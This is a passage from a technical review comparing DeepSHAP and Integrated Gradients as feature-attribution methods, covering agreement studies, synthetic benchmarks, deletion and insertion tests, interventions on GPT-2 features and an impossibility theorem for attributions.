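| Film reviews (Neely and colleagues) | BiLSTM | Padding token | Kendall, single texts | 0.70 to 0.81 |
| Pairs of texts (Neely and colleagues) | BiLSTM | Padding token | Kendall, single texts | 0.22 to 0.40 |
| All five text tasks (Neely and colleagues) | DistilBERT | Padding token | Kendall, single texts | 0.04 to 0.17 |
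| Raw EEG signal (*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods*) | InceptionTime | Flat signal or noise / 40 windows | Kendall, overall ranking | 0.36 to 0.44 |

On tabular data, *CyberShield analytics* compared Integrated Gradients with DeepLIFT, which is closely related to DeepSHAP, using the same zero baseline and a network with 67 features. At least three features appeared in both methods' top five, compared with about 0.4 expected by chance.

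Agreement was highest for small networks of weighted sums and ReLUs, as the theory predicts, and lowest for the transformer. Different baselines can lower agreement even in a very simple network. These patterns are suggestive, but the studies differ in several ways at once, and Kendall and Spearman figures are not on the same scale. By the rough conversion above, the raw EEG result corresponds to a Spearman correlation of 0.52 to 0.62, close to the figure for the language-model features. The contrast between the BiLSTM and DistilBERT is the most convincing evidence because the tasks and attribution software were the same.

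### Why agreement is weak evidence of correctness

Some researchers have used agreement with an established method as evidence that a new explanation is faithful. Neely and colleagues object that nobody knows which method should be the standard, and that several different rankings may describe the same prediction equally well. They conclude that rank correlation shows only whether two rankings are similar.

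DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients have a more specific problem, which is that they share much of their calculation. In particular, both multiply by the feature's change from the baseline, and that step alone can produce agreement. Here are two made-up methods that use the same baseline:

| Feature | Change from baseline | Average slope, method A | Average slope, method B | Attribution, A | Attribution, B |
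|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 10 | 18 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.7 | 8 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The methods rank the slopes in opposite orders (Kendall correlation −1), but their attributions have a correlation of +1 and the same total of 21. Both methods give feature 4 an attribution of zero, so with a black baseline both would fail to highlight a dark object.

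In Xie and Al-Moubayed's study, the methods' scores had a correlation of 1 for the linear classifier, but those scores mostly reflected sampling error. Each feature's overall score was its weight times the difference between its averages in two random samples of sentences. For the nonlinear classifier, DeepSHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another. When the researchers changed the features inside GPT-2 and measured the effect on its output, no method's ranking of the features by size of score had a correlation above 0.28 with the measured effects. This comparison is a little unfair because the methods were used to explain the small classifier, not GPT-2 itself.

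Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods work differently. The 0.93 agreement between Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM in the first depression study isn't very strong evidence, because Grad-CAM can't separate electrodes well and the researchers supplemented it with gradient times input. The 0.89 agreement with permutation is better evidence, since permutation uses no gradients. Huang and colleagues found that both DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients had correlations of about 0.95 or more with occlusion, which hides parts of the input and measures the change in output. But occlusion needs a value to replace the hidden parts, and if that value is also the baseline for the other two methods, all three can miss the same features.

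## Which method better reflects what the classifier uses

When DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients rank features differently, researchers have looked for evidence outside attribution methods, because a third method can't settle which ranking is better. Some generate artificial data so they know which features determine the label. Some delete or restore parts of an input and record how the network's score changes. Others change a feature inside a model and measure the effect on its output.

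Three studies from 2026 applied these tests to both methods. DeepSHAP did better on artificial data, and the two performed almost equally on images and on features inside a language model. All three studies ran Integrated Gradients from a single baseline and DeepSHAP from a background set, so DeepSHAP's advantage on artificial data may come partly from the difference in baselines.

### Artificial data with known answers

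In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) generated tables with 20 features and three classes. A formula gives each class a score, and the label is the class with the highest score after some random noise. Only the first five or six features appear in the formulas:

| Task | Scores of the three classes |
|---|---|
| Linear | Three weighted sums of x₁ to x₅ |
| Sparse nonlinear | sin x₁ + x₂², x₃x₄ + x₅, cos(x₁ + x₂) + x₄² |
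| Interaction | x₁x₂ + x₃, x₄x₅ + x₆, x₁x₄ + x₂x₅ |

Katakam trained a ReLU network with four hidden layers on each task. DeepSHAP used 200 training examples as baselines, and Integrated Gradients took 50 steps from the average input. Katakam then compared the attributions with "true" ones derived from the formulas, using only test cases that the network had classified correctly. These are the averages over four runs, each with new data and a new network:

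| Task | Method | Rank correlation with the truth | Overlap of top features | Attribution on noise features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | DeepSHAP | 0.642 | 0.801 | 0.160 |
| Linear | Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.685 | 0.245 |
| Sparse nonlinear | DeepSHAP | 0.511 | 0.515 | 0.409 |
| Sparse nonlinear | Integrated Gradients | 0.403 | 0.441 | 0.453 |
| Interaction | DeepSHAP | 0.466 | 0.478 | 0.496 |
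| Interaction | Integrated Gradients | 0.432 | 0.463 | 0.526 |

Lower values are better in the last column. DeepSHAP did better than Integrated Gradients in all nine comparisons, but it took about 33 seconds per test set, while Integrated Gradients took 2. Background sets had also done better than the average input in Koenen and Wright's ranking test. Katakam didn't run Expected Gradients, which would have shown how much of DeepSHAP's advantage came from its 200 baselines.

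The benchmark's "true" attributions are questionable on the two nonlinear tasks, because Katakam defined them as each feature's value times the slope of the class formula with respect to that feature. For the score x₃x₄ + x₅, with feature values of 2, 1 and 1.5, this definition gives attributions of 2, 2 and 1.5, which ranks x₅ last. Calculated exactly with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley both give 1, 1 and 1.5, which ranks x₅ first. The benchmark would penalize both methods for this difference, even though their attributions add up to the score of 3.5 and the "true" ones add up to 5.5.

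Katakam also tested a new method, AGOP-IxG. It multiplies each feature's change from the baseline by the gradient, filtered to keep the directions in which the network's output varies most over the training data. It had the best rank correlation and the least attribution on noise features in all three tasks. In two of them, the true attributions have the same form as the method's, a feature's value times a slope, so its lead there isn't surprising.

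The overlap scores have another problem in the sparse task, where each class formula contains at most three features but the list of top features has five. At least two features on the list therefore have a true attribution of zero, and a perfect method could miss them.

The benchmark also assumes that the network has learned the class formulas. On the nonlinear tasks, the networks fitted every training example, including those with noisy labels, but classified only about 85% of test cases correctly. Katakam puts this down to label noise, but a network that has memorised noisy labels may well rely on irrelevant features, in which case an accurate attribution would assign them some importance. The logits needn't follow the class formulas either, since adding the same quantity to all three logits leaves every probability unchanged.

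On real data, Katakam used a test called remove and retrain. It averages the attributions over the training set, replaces the highest-ranked features with their means, trains a new network and measures its accuracy. A good ranking should make accuracy fall quickly, so lower scores are better. Integrated Gradients scored 0.394 and DeepSHAP 0.397 on census data about income. On credit-card defaults, Integrated Gradients scored 0.381 and DeepSHAP 0.376. The scores of all five methods were about this close.

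Retraining ensures that the network is never tested on inputs unlike its training data. But the retrained network can learn to use other features that carry the same information. On the income data, accuracy rose from 81.5% to about 82% after the top 5–10% of features chosen by either method were removed. The test therefore measures which features are hard to replace, which may not be the ones the original network used.

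### Deleting and restoring parts of an image

A deletion test keeps the original network. The researcher replaces features in order of attribution, highest first, and records the score after each step. The area under the curve of these scores should be small. An insertion test starts from an empty image and adds the highest-ranked parts first, so the area should be large.

Both tests give the network images that are part photograph and part filler, and the score may fall just because such an image looks strange. The choice of filler can also decide which method wins. Suppose the output is x₁ + x₂ and the input is (1, 3). With a baseline of zero, the attributions are 1 and 3, so x₂ ranks first. With a baseline of (0, 2.5), they are 1 and 0.5, so x₁ ranks first. This is how the output of 4 changes when the test deletes one feature:

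| Filler | After deleting x₁ | After deleting x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| (0, 2.5) | 3 | 3.5 |

Each ranking scores better than the other when removed features are replaced with the baseline used to compute that ranking. Both sets of attributions are exact, so the test would only be rewarding a match between the replacement values and the baseline.

In *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation*, Ma, Yang and Townsend (2026) ran deletion and insertion tests on three networks. Two are ordinary classifiers, one for photographs of birds and one for land use in satellite images. The third marks burnt land in satellite images pixel by pixel, and Ma and colleagues explained its average logit over the burnt area. The satellite images have 13 or 6 channels, depending on the dataset, including infrared.

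Integrated Gradients took 300 steps, with the filler as its baseline, and DeepSHAP used 1,000 background samples. Ma and colleagues divided each image into 64 or 256 cells and added up the attributions within each cell, separately for each channel. With the average value of each channel as the filler, the results were:

| Images | Deletion, Integrated Gradients | Deletion, DeepSHAP | Insertion, Integrated Gradients | Insertion, DeepSHAP |
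|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.0112 | 0.0112 | 0.2895 | 0.2853 |
| Land use | 0.2097 | 0.2078 | 0.6621 | 0.6614 |
| Burnt land | 0.2160 | 0.2149 | 0.6291 | 0.6321 |

Ma and colleagues repeated the tests with zeros as the filler. Across all twelve comparisons, each method scored better in five, and two were ties. The largest difference in score was 0.004, and the standard error was about 0.02. Integrated Gradients should have had an advantage because its baseline was the filler, but the results don't show one.

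The tie between DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients is the best evidence that the two methods can be equally faithful on images, at least for whole regions. It doesn't show that they are equally faithful for individual pixels, because positive and negative attributions can cancel when they are summed within a region.

For the burnt-land images, Ma and colleagues also used ROAD, a removal test that aims to reduce the side effects of the values that replace the removed parts. When the test removed the most important parts first, Integrated Gradients scored 0.132, DeepSHAP 0.133 and Expected Gradients 0.135, where lower is better. The rank of Expected Gradients depends on how the test removes features, since on the ordinary deletion test it scored 0.185, clearly better than the other two, which scored 0.216 and 0.215.

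Ma and colleagues' method had the best score in every one of these tests. On the bird photographs, its insertion score was 0.713, more than twice that of DeepSHAP or Integrated Gradients. The method replaces only one cell of the image with filler, measures how much the logit drops, and divides the drop among the channels. A deletion test begins with almost the same operation, so the method's design explains part of its success.

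### Changing features inside a language model

Deletion tests change the input, whereas Xie and Al-Moubayed changed GPT-2's internal state, using features that their sparse autoencoder had extracted. DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients had scored 116 of these features for a small ReLU classifier of film reviews. For each feature, they raised its activation at the last word of a sentence, rebuilt GPT-2's internal state from the altered features, and measured how far the logit for "wonderful" moved relative to the logit for "awful".

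They compared these effects with the attributions in two ways, first by size alone and then with the signs included:

| Scores | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with signed effect |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Gradient times change from baseline | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| Strength of the classifier's input weights | −0.011 | No sign to compare |

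DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients tied again. Both methods' attributions correlated significantly with the size of a feature's effect on GPT-2 after correction for the number of tests. None of the signed correlations was significant, so a positive attribution was not a usable guide to the direction of the effect.

Even the correlations with size are fragile. When the researchers changed the feature at every word, the correlations fell to 0.210 for DeepSHAP and 0.152 for Integrated Gradients, and neither was significant. When they repeated the analysis on ten random draws of 20 features, no correlation was significant after the correction.

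The low numbers may be partly due to the mismatch between GPT-2 and the small classifier that the methods explained. Making the same changes to the classifier's own inputs would test fidelity more fairly. The experiment is more useful for comparing the two methods, because the mismatch affects both.

The attributions in the table are averages over many sentences. Xie and Al-Moubayed checked DeepSHAP, but not Integrated Gradients, on single sentences by switching off active features. DeepSHAP's attributions had an average correlation of 0.08 with the size of the effect and 0.09 with its direction.

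Another test used sentences edited so that the cause of the change was known. When a clause with a sentiment word was added, the attributions distinguished the features that had changed from random ones with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. When a sentiment word was deleted, the score was about 0.5, although GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction in 77% of cases. These scores come from a linear classifier, for which Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values are identical, so they can't show which approach is better. They do suggest that attribution is poor at identifying something that is missing.

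Interventions can go wrong in much the same way as deletion, because a large enough change creates a combination of activations that the model never produces on real text. Xie and Al-Moubayed limited this risk by choosing the smallest change with a measurable effect and scaling it to each feature's usual activation.

### Older benchmarks on images and text

An earlier comparison included Expected Gradients, so it can partly separate the baseline from the rule for dividing credit. In *IG²*, Zhuo and Ge (2024) ran Integrated Gradients from a black image or zeros. Expected Gradients and DeepSHAP both sampled their baselines from examples of other classes. The tasks were recognising objects in ImageNet photographs, sorting questions by type, finding faults on silicon wafers and recognising attributes of faces:

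| Task and measure | Integrated Gradients | Expected Gradients | DeepSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, match with human outlines | 0.536 | 0.666 | 0.694 |
| Photographs, insertion | 0.476 | 0.557 | 0.543 |
| Photographs, deletion | 0.205 | 0.116 | 0.206 |
| Questions, insertion | 0.937 | 0.940 | 0.933 |
| Questions, deletion | 0.159 | 0.141 | 0.170 |
| Wafers, match with expert outlines | 0.732 | 0.850 | 0.863 |
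| Wafers, insertion | 0.829 | 0.883 | 0.890 |
| Wafers, deletion | 0.061 | 0.038 | 0.029 |
| Faces, match with outlines | 0.705 | 0.698 | 0.699 |
| Faces, insertion | 0.740 | 0.737 | 0.750 |
| Faces, deletion | 0.314 | 0.293 | 0.309 |

Lower scores are better for deletion, and higher scores are better for the other measures. On the first measure, DeepSHAP beat Integrated Gradients by 0.158, and sampling the baselines closed 0.130 of that gap. Most of the improvement therefore came from the baselines, though a reader who saw only the first and last columns would probably credit DeepSHAP's rules.

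When both methods used sampled baselines, DeepSHAP scored better in six of the eleven comparisons and Expected Gradients in five. DeepSHAP was better on every measure for wafers and worse on both measures for questions. On the photographs, its maps matched the human outlines better, but Expected Gradients scored much better on deletion. The outlines show where people see the object, but the network may also use the background. Zhuo and Ge were testing their own method, which had the best score on most of these measures.

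Artificial images avoid the need for hand-drawn outlines. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2024) placed T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on noisy backgrounds and trained networks to tell the shapes apart. They tested sixteen attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP. Popular methods often did no better than random maps or an edge detector. Explanations for the same task could also differ greatly between network architectures.

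Clark and colleagues were particularly interested in suppressor variables, which are unrelated to the label on their own but help a model remove noise from other features. Suppose x₁ is a signal plus noise and x₂ is the noise alone. The best classifier computes x₁ − x₂. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 3, the input is (4, 3). With a baseline of zero, DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients both attribute 4 to x₁ and −3 to x₂.

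Clark and colleagues would count the −3 as a mistake, because x₂ has no statistical connection with the label. But this classifier does use x₂, and without it the output would be 4 instead of 1. Their benchmark is therefore a good test of whether a map shows where the information about the label is, but a map that accurately reflects what the classifier uses can fail it.

### A theorem against both methods

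Many people use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. A rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, and a doctor may want to know whether a watermark affects the diagnosis from an X-ray. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that for such questions, a large class of methods can be no better than guessing.

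The idea works with a single feature. Take two functions:

$$p(x) = 1 - |x - 1|, \qquad q(x) = |x - 1| - 1$$

The functions p and q are both 0 at x = 0 and at x = 2, so with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, completeness forces the attribution to be 0 for both. But raising x slightly above 2 lowers p and raises q, so a user can't tell from the attribution which way the output will move. Functions that are identical near the input can also have different attributions. The function 2 − x equals p near x = 2, but its attribution is −2.

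Now suppose a user sees an attribution of 0 and answers "falling" with probability h. The user is right about p with probability h and right about q with probability 1 − h. The two add up to 1, which is what a coin toss achieves. In general, if sensitivity and specificity are the worst-case probabilities of a right answer for falling and for rising functions, then

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

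The theorem extends this to many features, under the following conditions:

- The attributions are complete.
- The method is linear in a particular sense. If the function is a sum of separate curves, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own curve would get alone.
- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and at least some of the baselines lie outside the range in which the user wants to change it.
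- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave in either way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Integrated Gradients and the exact Shapley value satisfy the first two conditions. Bilodeau and colleagues don't discuss DeepSHAP, which is complete but not linear in this sense. The two equivalent networks that Sundararajan and colleagues used against DeepLIFT, f and g, give a counterexample. Because f and g have the same output for every input, g − f + x₁ always equals x₁, so a linear method must attribute zero to x₂. At (3, 1), with a baseline of zero, DeepSHAP attributes 3.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂.

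The same limit applies to DeepSHAP as long as the possible models include small ReLU networks with a separate branch for each feature. The functions in the proof are sums of one-feature curves, and a network can compute each curve in its own branch. The functions p and q are themselves networks of this kind. Completeness then requires DeepSHAP to give each feature exactly the change in its own branch, as Integrated Gradients would.

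The theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions may be more reliable for trained networks than for p and q. One of two replies from Bilodeau and colleagues is a calculation for the functions axⁿ − x at x = 1, with n at least 2 and a drawn from a normal distribution. If the average of xⁿ over the baselines is between ½ and 1, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs in more than a quarter of cases. These functions have only one feature, so completeness alone determines the attribution, and the result also applies to DeepSHAP.

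The other reply is an experiment on five tabular and three image datasets. For each dataset, the researchers trained ten networks and took 20 test examples. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output rose and whether it changed by an unusual amount. They then tried to predict both from the attributions. Integrated Gradients and SHAP did about as well as random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients did much better on some tabular tasks, but on images every method was near chance.

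"SHAP" refers to KernelSHAP for the tabular data and to a method that masks groups of pixels for the images, so DeepSHAP itself remains untested. The image experiment also scored single pixels, so a method could score poorly and still identify an important region.

An attribution of 0 for p at x = 2 is correct, because the output is the same at the input and the baseline, but it doesn't show that the feature has no influence nearby. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a study that drew this inference, taking Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain entry criteria for cancer trials had no effect on the trials' survival results.

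### Testing the question directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the network on inputs chosen to find out. For example, to learn whether a diagnosis depends on a watermark, one can change the watermark's pixels and see whether the diagnosis changes.

They prove that this works if there is a limit to how fast the output can change. Suppose it can change by at most L per unit of the feature, and somewhere within a range of width δ the feature moves the output by ε. The output must then differ from its starting value over a stretch at least ε/L wide. A random test value lands in that stretch with probability at least ε/(Lδ), so n tests all miss it with probability at most

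$$\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

For L = 1, a range of 0.05 and an effect of 0.01, each test has at least a 20% chance of finding the effect, and 20 tests have an almost 99% chance of finding it. If the feature has no effect, the tests never find one. The calculation doesn't involve choosing a baseline.

The number of tests grows exponentially with the number of features that must change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect an effect of this size more than 90% of the time. That is feasible for a small patch but not for searching a whole photograph. DeepSHAP or Integrated Gradients could still help choose which patch to test first, but a low attribution would not justify skipping a patch that a doctor already suspects.
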